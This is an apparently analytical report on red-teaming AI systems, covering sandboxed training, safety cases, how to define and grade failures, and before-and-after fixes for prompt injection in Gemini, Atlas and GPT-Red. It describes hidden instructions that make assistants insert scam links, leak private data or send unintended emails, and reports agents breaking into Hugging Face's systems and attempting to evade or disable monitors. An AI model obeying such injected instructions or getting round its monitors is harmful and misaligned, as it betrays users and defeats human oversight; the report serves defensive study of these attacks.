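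Most of these tests concerned what a model could do once people had access to it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, requires safeguards before deployment for systems with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. Only "Critical" systems, which could create new routes to such harm, also need safeguards during development.

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened before any customer had used the agents. A red team that waited for the release candidate would have been too late to prevent that kind of incident.

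OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, which makes the successful behaviour more likely. The company used the pause to strengthen and red-team its research environments and to expand its monitoring. The new security standards caused significant costs and delays, and a significant number of jobs involving its coming Astra model were still on hold in mid-August.

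In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a more permanent procedure. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI extends the idea to training, before any decision to deploy. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

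Such a case for training the email assistant might include the claim that the model cannot send a message to a real person. The developers would support this claim with a description of the sandbox, the isolated environment where the model practises on invented mailboxes. They would also need evidence that messages cannot leave the sandbox, which a red team can provide by trying to get one out.

The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that, under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should use checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, to attack the sandboxes and the research computers that host them. They should also red-team every service the model could touch during training, such as a stored copy of web pages. These attempts are subject to a safety analysis, presumably because a model that is good at finding a way out might escape.

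Under the guidelines, developers should also correct training tasks that a model can cheat on and set limits on how often it may recognise that it is being tested before training must stop. They should store transcripts of the agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter, and have a monitoring system that alerts a member of staff and pauses the run before it causes harm. Red teamers could usefully attack each of these measures, since a monitor that misses a disguised action is as much of a weakness as a hole in the sandbox. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that OpenAI has tested its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced agents to evade the monitors or switch them off.

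The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a sequence of stages that continues up to release. A model begins in research, where it trains and runs in sandboxes without access to the live internet. OpenAI's employees then use it for practical work before it becomes available to customers. It must pass a safety review each time it moves to the next stage. During the research stage, OpenAI continuously has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape the security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

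Models carry out the attacks in these exercises, so the people on the red team can spend more time deciding what to attempt and judging the results. The exercises must be continuous because the model keeps changing, and a sandbox that contained one checkpoint may not contain a more capable one a month later.

This kind of testing is easier for people who work close to the researchers, because someone with access only to a finished chatbot can't examine the sandbox, the stored web pages or the monitor. But METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring system showed that the testers don't have to be permanent members of the research team.

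### The European code's timetable

European rules have also moved evaluation earlier. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it promise to fully assess the most serious risks before they put such a model on the European market, and to run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. Each developer defines its own trigger points, for example by elapsed time, computing power used in training or stage of development.

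The code also addresses a common complaint among evaluators, that developers give them too little time. It expects developers to allow enough time to design, run and analyse the tests, and suggests that at least 20 business days would suit most risks and methods. That is about four weeks, twice as long as Microsoft's exercise with phi-4. The comparison is rough, because phi-4 is much smaller than the models the chapter covers and the exercise was only one part of its safety testing.

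Developers keep considerable freedom under these rules. A company could run a test halfway through main training if it defines its trigger points by computing power, or might wait until that training is over if it defines them by stage. Lighter evaluations do not have to involve a red team, since an automated benchmark can be enough.

OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that May to explain how its practices fit the code and a similar California law. The processes it describes apply to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models that only its employees use, but for these internal models they cover only the risk that a model gets around human oversight. An internal email assistant that disabled its own monitoring would raise that risk, but one that wrote offensive summaries would not.

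### Do companies follow their own procedures?

A company's description of its procedure is good evidence of what it considers proper practice, but much weaker evidence of what happens just before a launch. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, describe in detail five of more than 80 operations, which they chose to illustrate their lessons. These cases don't show how often a product team received a serious finding and shipped anyway.

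Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed industry cases and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but they think that presenting red teaming, as publicly defined, as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of protection with little substance. A company could do both, and its published account would not reveal whether its private red teaming was effective.

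The Pentagon's auditors could inspect the organisations concerned and return years later, which is how they discovered that red teams' findings remained unfixed. AI companies have been slower to accept that sort of check. In the three policies that METR compared, the companies said only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or outside parties. In November 2026, Business Standard found that much of the testing still took place inside the companies that develop the models.

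OpenAI's plan for training raises the same problem. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the plan would be "miles ahead" of current practice if fully implemented, but he was unsure it would be enough. Parts of the plan would make it easier to check whether the company had waited for red-team results before resuming training. An outside auditor with access to unalterable transcripts could compare the date of each red-team exercise with the date training resumed.

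## Research on agreeing what counts as a failure

A red teamer on the email project sends a message with a hidden instruction, and the assistant's summary ends with the scammer's link. The red teamer reports a failure. The product manager points out that the summary also called the message suspicious, and that the attack took forty tries. Both objections could be fair, and to settle them, testers and builders have to turn this one output into a test whose result both groups will accept. The table shows one possible test with illustrative numbers.

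| Decision | Possible answer for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Which harm? | A customer follows a scammer's link because the assistant displayed it |
| What counts as a failure? | The summary shows a link that appears only in a hidden instruction, even beside a warning |
| How capable is the attacker? | Can send email, but cannot see the company's code or the summaries |
| How many attempts? | 200 messages drawn at random from a larger collection, with one summary of each |
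| Who grades the summaries? | A language model, checked against two people's verdicts on a sample |
| What is the pass mark? | The upper end of the 95% interval for the failure rate is below 5% |
| How will the team notice over-refusal? | The assistant must also summarise 200 harmless messages properly |

Researchers have studied most of these decisions, mainly through published experiments on models. Much less of the evidence comes from companies where testers and builders had to agree on what counts as a failure.

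### Saying what the harm is

Many published experiments do not define harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on what the grading software counted as harmful.

Without a clear definition of failure, testers may count acceptable answers as failures. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were about political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering them would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven and would be plainly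 allowed in two. Chu and colleagues had reported an attack success rate above 80% in that category for two of OpenAI's models.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, propose a remedy from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured disputed ideas such as democracy. Their approach has four levels. The email team would start with the broad idea of an unsafe summary, which probably means something different to each department. It would then narrow this idea by explicitly defining something observable, such as a link that appears only in a hidden instruction. It would use that definition to develop its instruments, including the graders' guidelines and the scoring rule. The last level is the measurement itself, for example 6 failures in 200 attempts.

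Separating the levels lets different people contribute to each. A customer-support manager can say whether a link beside a warning should count as a failure without knowing how the grader works. Wallach and colleagues give the example of measuring text that demeans social groups, where people with disabilities might object that the definition overlooks calling them "inspirational". If the definition exists only inside grading software, few people outside engineering can raise such an objection.

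Wallach and colleagues support this proposal with argument and examples, but do not test whether teams that follow it agree sooner or measure better. They anticipate the objection that it is too much trouble, and reply that a team that already thinks about its assumptions should have little extra work to do and may discover assumptions it had missed.

Some harms need more discussion than others. Feffer and Sinha distinguish "dissentive" risks, whose definition or seriousness people dispute, from "consentive" risks, which they consider unacceptable in any context. Of the 104 research papers they classified, 69 dealt only with disputed risks, such as hate speech, and 19 only with agreed ones, such as leaks of private information. The email team could probably agree in an afternoon on what counts as leaking a password, but might need weeks to agree on when a summary of an offensive message is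 itself offensive.

People also often disagree about whether a response must be harmful to count as a failure, or whether it is enough that the model complied. Wan and colleagues used different rules for different requests. When a prompt asked for help with weapons or hacking, they counted a response as a failure if it offered steps towards the goal, even if those steps would not work. They counted fake news as a failure only if the text could cause harm, which excluded obvious jokes.

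Suppose a hidden instruction makes the email assistant write its summary in French. A security specialist would want to count this as a failure, because the same weakness could let a scammer insert a link. The product manager might consider it odd but harmless. They could avoid the argument by recording both how often the assistant obeys a hidden instruction and how often its summary could hurt a customer.

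*How Salesforce Builds Reproducible Red Teaming Infrastructure* describes how the business software company tries to agree on what counts as a failure. Product teams fill in a form about how a product will work and what safeguards it has. If the company's responsible-AI staff decide the product needs a review, they identify its risks and design tests with the product team. Salesforce recommends writing the definitions with product and engineering staff, keeping a glossary for words that colleagues use in slightly different senses, and setting thresholds for the people who grade outputs. The company admits its test plans sometimes lack detail, and it gives no figures on whether the process reduced disagreements.

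### Getting two people to the same verdict

A definition of failure is not much use if two careful people apply it differently. To measure how consistently people apply one, researchers have several people grade the same responses separately, then calculate a score such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

For *Code Red!* (2025), a study of harmful programming requests, three of the researchers graded 1,000 responses. They first discussed the labels, extended the definitions and chose examples, then worked independently. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.95. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of responses on a five-point scale and reached an alpha of 0.799, though it was much lower, at 0.534, for responses from Claude Sonnet 3.5. The two studies used different tasks and numbers of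 raters, so the gap does not prove that the discussion beforehand made the difference, but such a discussion is still a precaution that takes little effort.

In both studies, raters had trouble telling a refusal from a harmless but unhelpful reply. This confusion hardly affects a count of harmful responses, but it would affect a check for over-refusal, so the email team should define a refusal as carefully as it defines a failure.

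Agreement can also be shallow. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's harm ratings differed by up to 100 points between prompts that had the same dangerous content but different wording. The paper suggests that raters without specialist knowledge respond to how a text sounds. Wan and colleagues noticed a related problem while grading. Someone who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

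*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that ambiguous criteria or disagreements of principle can leave an item with several "correct" ratings, which makes it hard to check an automated grader against human ratings. The summary that displayed a link and called the message suspicious could be such a case. Adding more graders would not settle it, because the definition of a failure has to specify whether a warning is enough.

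### How strong an attacker, and how many tries

An attack success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which Huang and colleagues compared two ways to make a model comply with harmful requests. Huang and colleagues' method, which varies the settings a model uses to choose its words, succeeded on 89% of requests. GCG, an older method that adds a computed string of characters to the request, succeeded on 31%.

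But the new method generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most harmful-looking one for grading, whereas GCG had only one response. If tries are independent, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²). The comparison therefore cannot show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments on Llama 2, an older model from Meta. With one try per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under most settings. With 49 tries, it rose as the settings made the model's word choice more random. In another experiment, they sent Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts to the model 50 times each, without any trick. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 elaborate attack methods had scored 88% in Chu and colleagues' study. The two experiments used different graders,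 so the figures are not strictly comparable, but simply repeating a request seems to achieve much of what elaborate attacks do.

The forty tries in the red teamer's report are therefore part of the result. A scammer can send forty emails for almost nothing, so the product manager can't dismiss the attack just because it took many tries. But the scammer can't read the customers' summaries to see which wording came closest to working, as the red teamer could. The red teamer should therefore write all the messages before seeing any summaries, unless the test is meant to represent a scammer who has opened an account to practise on, in which case the red teamer should be free to adapt.

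Feffer and Sinha found no consensus in the literature on what an attacker can do. Some researchers assumed an attacker could only write prompts, while others assumed an attacker could corrupt the training data or use large amounts of computing power.

### Graders and their mistakes

The grader decides whether each response is a failure. It may be a person, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, a list of refusal phrases or a general language model with written instructions. People are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of responses, so companies and researchers often automate the grading.

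Wan and colleagues tested eight automated graders on identical responses. They attacked two older Llama models with GCG, using 520 harmful requests for each model, and one of the researchers graded all 1,040 responses by hand. She found that the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on one model and 5.0% on the other, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The success rates from the automated graders ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

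Two of the graders gave opposite results on which model failed more often. One put the failure rate at 4.4% for the older model and 1.9% for the newer one, partly because it missed fake news and fake reviews. The other put it at 3.5% for the older model and 7.7% for the newer one, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Results also depended on the threshold for failure. One grader rated harm from 1 to 5, and the success rate it measured fell from 4.6% to 1.3% when only a 5 counted as a failure instead of a 3 or more.

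All eight graders agreed that 918 responses were harmless and 10 were harmful. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the human grader had marked as successful attacks. A language model with explicit criteria and a yes-or-no answer came closest to the human grader's verdicts. Wan and colleagues treat those verdicts only as a reference point, because they came from one person and another could have graded some responses differently.

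*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse performance by automated graders. Its researchers used five kinds of attack on four models and collected 6,642 responses that one automated grader had flagged as harmful. People then graded these responses, and the paper counts 1,437 (about 22%) as harmful, although it apparently prints its percentages the wrong way round. Four other automated graders did only slightly better than chance on average when tested on samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

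These responses were unusually hard to grade because the researchers had excluded everything the first grader considered safe, including most plain refusals, so the result does not mean that automated graders are wrong half the time in ordinary use. It is consistent with Wan and colleagues' finding that graders mostly fail on disputed cases. Adding more graders did not reliably fix the errors, because for some kinds of request the graders agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

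False alarms also accumulate when an attacker has many tries. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of safe summaries, a red teamer who collects 100 safe summaries has about an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms. That attack generated many candidate responses and selected the one that looked most harmful to a grader.

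Newer models still make mistakes as graders. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested five of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on classifying 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The models caught 79% to 89% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 9% to 17% of the harmless ones. Grading requests is a different task from grading responses, so the email team would have to measure its own grader's errors.

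It would also have to measure the grader's error rates separately for each version of the assistant. Chouldechova and colleagues show why with two imaginary systems that both fail on half of all attacks. A grader is right 80% of the time about each system, but it misses more failures in the first and raises more false alarms about the second. On average, it would report a failure rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. Similarly, a fix that only changes the style of the assistant's replies could lower the reported rate without preventing any failures.

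### Six failures in 200 attempts

Suppose the email team runs its test and the grader flags 6 of the 200 summaries, a failure rate of 3%. If the grader is always right, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 1.4% to 6.4%. Another 200 messages from the same collection could easily produce 3 or 10 failures.

If the team fixes the problem and then sees no failures in 300 attempts, it still can't claim that the failure rate is zero. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of the upper limit at 95% confidence, which here is 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same rule to public benchmarks, where no failures in 520 prompts leaves an upper limit of 0.57%. A system that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 73% chance of completing a 313-prompt benchmark without a failure, and the tester would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that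 chance below 5%.

A small failure rate can still matter to customers. If the assistant fails on 1% of attempts, a scammer who sends 100 messages has about a 63% chance of at least one success, provided the attempts are independent.

The grader's mistakes change these figures. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, which uses the share of real failures the grader catches and the share of safe responses it wrongly flags. The correction subtracts the second share from the flagged rate, then divides by the difference between the two shares. If the email team's grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe summaries, the estimated true rate is (3 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or about 1.1%, and roughly four of the six flags would be false alarms.

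The pass mark needs a matching adjustment, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the formula. If the company tolerates a true failure rate of up to 1%, this grader would flag about 2.9% of summaries at that limit.

The team has to estimate the grader's two rates from summaries that people have also graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that the final interval should also include the uncertainty from this smaller sample. One false alarm in 50 safe summaries suggests a rate of 2%, but the real rate could plausibly be from well under 1% to about 10%. At 10%, the grader should have flagged about 20 summaries even if the assistant had never failed. With so small a sample, the team would learn more by having people read the six flagged summaries and a random selection of the rest.

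These calculations assume that the 200 messages are a random sample of the attacks the company cares about and that the results are independent of each other. Red teamers' attacks break both assumptions, because testers choose messages they expect to work and alter each one after seeing how the last one did. If the 200 messages are 20 versions of each of ten ideas, the team has closer to ten observations than 200, and the interval of 1.4% to 6.4% is too narrow. The 63% figure has the same weakness, since 100 copies of one message may nearly all succeed or nearly all fail.

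Scammers don't choose their attacks at random either, so a low success rate on a random sample gives little assurance if one message in the collection works every time. They would keep sending that message. The email team could describe its collection and report the success rate for a random sample from it, then separately list the hand-picked attacks that succeeded.

Developers' published figures often mix different kinds of count. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in their reports. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. In its Gemini report, Google counted a challenge as a success if any of between 5 and 30 attempts worked. None of these counts can be treated as a number of independent attempts, and nobody can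 calculate an upper limit for a reported 0% without knowing how many attempts it is based on.

### Counting refusals as well

An assistant that refuses to summarise any message containing a link would pass the test, but customers would stop using it. The email team therefore also needs to test it on harmless messages that resemble attacks, such as a delivery notice with a tracking link or a colleague's note that begins "ignore my last email". The team should grade these as carefully as the attacks and set a separate pass mark for them.

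Published research seldom includes this check. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only four reported a refusal rate and only three reported some measure of usefulness. Feffer and Sinha link over-refusal to researchers' focus on disputed harms, and cite a model that would not explain how to buy a can of Coke.

### Should the pass mark come before the test?

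If the email team had agreed only on a failure rate "below 5%", the product manager could cite the observed 3% and declare success, while the red teamer could cite the upper limit of 6.4% from the same data and ask for a delay. With a launch date approaching, the more senior person would probably prevail. A pass mark that specifies the calculation in advance prevents this bargaining, because both sides agree to it before they know which calculation would favour them.

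Feffer and Sinha want teams to answer several questions before red teaming begins, including how much risk is acceptable. In all six exercises they reviewed, testers found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and Sinha often could not tell whether the fixes had been sufficient. Each release may have been justified, but an outsider would need a threshold set in advance to check this. Feffer and Sinha have not tested whether their questions change what companies decide.

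A fixed mark covers only harms that somebody foresaw, which is the case against relying on it. A red team that spends all its time on 200 prescribed attempts is running a benchmark and has no time to look for the unfamiliar harms that Bullwinkel and colleagues want red teams to find. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt open-ended red teaming from most of their criticism for a similar reason: one example is enough to prove that an unknown problem exists, without measuring how often it occurs.

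Loose instructions don't guarantee variety, however. Feffer and Sinha report that some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. They argue that specific instructions bias testers towards problems the company already expects, while vague ones may produce findings with little relevance to real use.

A company can set the pass mark for known failures in advance and still reserve time for unrestricted attacks. It then also needs to write a rule beforehand for findings that fit no existing definition. Suppose the assistant shows no scammer's links in 300 attempts, but a red teamer gets it to copy a bank's security code from one message into the summary of another. The product has passed the link test, which doesn't cover security codes. One confirmed case of this leak is serious enough to hold the launch while someone with authority decides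 what to do. The team can define the failure and measure its rate afterwards.

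## Before-and-after measurements of repeated testing and fixing

Once a red team and the developers agree on what counts as a failure, they can measure failures, fix the system and measure again. Several developers have published results from this process, and most report large improvements. The size of the improvement depends heavily on who attacks the repaired system and what methods they use.

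### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the most detailed accounts of repeated testing and fixing. Phi-3 is a family of language models that Microsoft released in April 2024, one of them small enough to run on a phone. Its developers repeated a cycle of five stages.

| Stage | Who did it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
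| Collecting safety data | Developers | Adapted public datasets and created new examples in response to the red team's reports |
| Safety post-training | Developers | Mixed the safety examples with ordinary ones and trained the model on both |
| Benchmarks | Developers | Compared several versions and chose which to send to the red team |
| Red teaming | Microsoft's central AI red team | Attacked the release candidates |
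| Identifying weaknesses | Not assigned to one team | Combined the benchmark results with the red team's findings to guide the next round |

The red team worked independently of the developers. It imitated ordinary users who ask directly for harmful content, and moderately skilled attackers who disguise a request or work up to it over a conversation. The team automated much of this with PyRIT, its open-source testing tool, and corrected the automatic grades by hand.

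The developers turned the red team's reports into training data for either supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation, depending on which worked better. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a good response to a prompt. In direct preference optimisation, it trains on a better and a worse response to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one. For the email assistant, the prompt could be a message with a hidden instruction, the better response a summary that ignores the instruction, and the worse response a summary that ends with the scammer's link.

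Haider and colleagues gave the models a set of the red team's prompts before and after several rounds of testing and fixing. Harmful responses fell by 75% on average. The red team wrote the prompts to provoke harmful responses, so the failure rates are higher than ordinary users would see.

The developers also ran XSTest, a public benchmark for excessive caution, which contains 200 requests a model should refuse and 250 it should answer.

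| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B (Google) | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Phi-3-medium refused 31 of the 250 harmless requests. Llama 3 refused six, and it refused slightly more of the harmful requests than Phi-3-medium did, so a model of this size could be about as cautious as Phi-3-medium while refusing fewer harmless requests. Haider and colleagues give no refusal rates from before the cycle, so it is unclear how much of the over-refusal the cycle caused.

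### How much did the cycle contribute?

The 75% fall was measured without a comparison group. During the cycle, the developers adapted public datasets, used GPT-4 to rewrite responses, added their own examples and trained the models in two ways. Some of these changes would probably have reduced harmful responses even without the red team. A fairer test would be to train a second copy of each model for just as long on public safety data alone, then have a new red team attack both copies. Haider and colleagues believe repeated rounds dealt with many more risks than a single round typically can, but they don't report results for a single round.

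Another problem is that the test prompts came from the same red team whose reports shaped the training. Haider and colleagues do not say whether they kept these prompts, or close variants of them, out of the training data.

One of Microsoft's automated tests, in which GPT-4 played the attacker, gave more mixed results. Phi-2, an earlier Microsoft model, continued harmful text in 2.9% of cases, while the Phi-3 models did so in 1.0% or fewer. But when the attacker asked for a summary of harmful material, the rate was 14.4% for Phi-2 and still 10.0% to 11.2% for Phi-3. The Phi-3 models were no less likely than Phi-2 to reproduce protected material that belonged to others. Because Phi-2 is a different model, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the cycle either, but it suggests that progress varied with the type of harm.

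In this case, a central red team received release candidates from the developers, so the result gives no evidence about whether embedded red teamers would have done better or worse.

### How a model can learn the test

Training a model on a red team's prompts can lower its failure rate without making customers any safer, which is why Google DeepMind hides some prompts from its developers. The model may also learn to resist only the kinds of attack that one red team tends to use.

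The developers can also mislead themselves by choosing the best-scoring of many versions. Suppose they train 20 versions of the email assistant, each with a true failure rate of 3%, and test each on 200 messages. They should expect about six failures per version, but there is about a 70% chance that at least one version will show two or fewer by luck. If they pick that version and publish its score, they will report an improvement that never happened. They can avoid this by testing the chosen version again on new messages.

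The value of a before-and-after result depends on how much the second test differs from the training.

| Test after the fix | Example for the email assistant | What a lower failure rate would show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts used in training | The red teamer's original message | The model handles these cases |
| New prompts of the same kind | Other messages with hidden links | The fix covers similar attacks |
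| A new setting | Hidden instructions in calendar invitations | The fix does not depend on the feature where testers found the problem |
| An attacker who adapts to the fix | A red teamer who studies the repaired assistant and adjusts each attempt | The assistant has become harder to attack |

The Phi-3 measurement belongs in one of the first two rows. Other developers have published harder tests.

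### Successful attacks per hour

More than 350 people red-teamed Meta's Llama 2 models, according to *Llama 2* (2023), the company's paper on them. The testers included employees, contractors and specialists in subjects such as election fraud and cybersecurity. They attacked successive versions over several months, and the developers used the results for further training. For each exercise, Meta calculated the average number of prompts per tester per hour that produced a response that broke its rules.

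For the version with 7 billion parameters, successful attacks per tester per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, or from one about every 33 minutes to one about every two and a quarter hours. The testers could invent new attacks each time, which made this a harder test than replaying old prompts. But the rate also depends on the testers, and would fall if later ones were less skilled or had run out of ideas.

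Meta also tested each new version on the prompts that had worked in the previous exercise, and on average it resisted 90% of them. If the fixes had worked equally well against new attacks, a single round would have cut the hourly rate from 1.8 to about 0.18, but it was still 0.45 after several rounds. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because testers spend their time on whatever they expect to work. Still, the gap suggests that the training was better at stopping old attacks than new ones.

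Automated attacks were a bigger problem for the finished model. In one set of results in *HarmBench* (2024), a framework for comparing attacks, direct harmful requests succeeded 3.0% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter model, and attacks written by people succeeded 2.8% of the time. GCG, which adds a computed string of characters, succeeded 58% of the time. A model that has become hard for people to trick may therefore still be vulnerable to a computer search. Wan and colleagues found much lower rates with GCG on two older Llama models, so the exact figure depends on the set-up and the grader.

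Llama 2 also refused more harmless requests as the developers added safety data. These refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 prompts that only looked dangerous, such as one asking for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

### Attacks that adapt to the fix

Google DeepMind has studied the email assistant's problem in Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines hidden instructions that make Gemini pass a user's private information, such as a passport number, to an attacker.

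The researchers used automated attacks to generate thousands of successful injections in invented conversations. For each one, they produced a safe response in which the model ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked. They then trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples, which included attacks through email but none through calendar events, so they could check whether the fix carried over to a new feature.

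The first test replayed 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against the previous model, Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The automated attackers then targeted Gemini 2.5 directly, adjusting their attempts to its responses.

| Attack method | Feature | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
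| Actor Critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Beam Search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP and Actor Critic search for effective attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for strings of random-looking text that work. After training, the attacks' success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points. Training almost eliminated successful Beam Search attacks but made little difference to TAP's success rate in the calendar, the feature missing from the training data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped after the first test.

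Adaptive attacks also changed how effective other defences appeared. The researchers tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, each against three attack methods. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks that adapted to the defence did at least as well as attacks developed without it. In the other eight they did worse, perhaps because the defended model gave the automated search little useful feedback. A red team should therefore try both adaptive and non-adaptive attacks.

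One of the most effective defences was a warning, placed after the untrusted text, that told the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, TAP's success rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 with the warning, compared with 94.6% on the retrained Gemini 2.5 without it. With both the warning and the retraining, the rate was 6.2%. Product engineers can add a warning without retraining the model, so a red team that reports only to the model's trainers may miss the easiest fix. However, the warning could stop users from sharing their own information when they want to, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it suits their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one malicious action.

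For the adaptive test, the researchers used the same three attack methods they had used to create the training data, so an attacker with a different method might do better. However, the comparison may understate what the training achieved, because Gemini 2.5 was a more capable model than Gemini 2.0, and Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

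### OpenAI's automated attackers

OpenAI runs a similar loop for the agent in its Atlas web browser that can click and type on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack this agent. The attacking model proposes a hidden instruction, and a simulator returns the reasoning and actions the agent would produce in response. The attacking model revises the instruction several times before choosing a final version. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

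OpenAI trains the agent to resist the attacks that succeed, and uses records of those attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards. By December 2025 this process had produced a new version of the agent for all Atlas users. OpenAI reported that the attacker had found strategies that appeared in neither its human red-teaming campaign nor outside reports. But it gave no attack success rates from before or after the update, and it thought prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

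OpenAI published some figures in *GPT‑Red* (July 2026). GPT-Red is an attacker that OpenAI trained by having it play against a group of defending models. It earned rewards for causing failures, and the defenders earned them for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. Requiring the defenders to finish the task discourages them from refusing everything.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on to fail on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The test scenarios were new, but the attacker was the one whose attacks had shaped the training. Other tests left more room for doubt:

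- On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as the company's best model from four months earlier.
- An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a type of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI put the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol at below 10%.
- The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeeded. An attacker who can keep trying would therefore probably get through.

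OpenAI also reports that the training left the model's normal abilities intact. It says it tested for over-refusal but doesn't publish the refusal rates.

In one comparison, on scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on, it successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, while human red teamers succeeded in 13%. People also cannot write enough attacks to supply this kind of training. But someone still has to specify what the attacker controls and what counts as success in every practice scenario. OpenAI's technical paper, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026), acknowledges that the attacker has had less training on long conversations, on inputs other than text and on getting models to break content rules. Human red teamers could probably contribute more in these areas.

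### AI agents that devise the fixes

OpenAI automated the search for attacks, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes automating the search for mitigations. The researchers gave AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception, prompt injection and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong). Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

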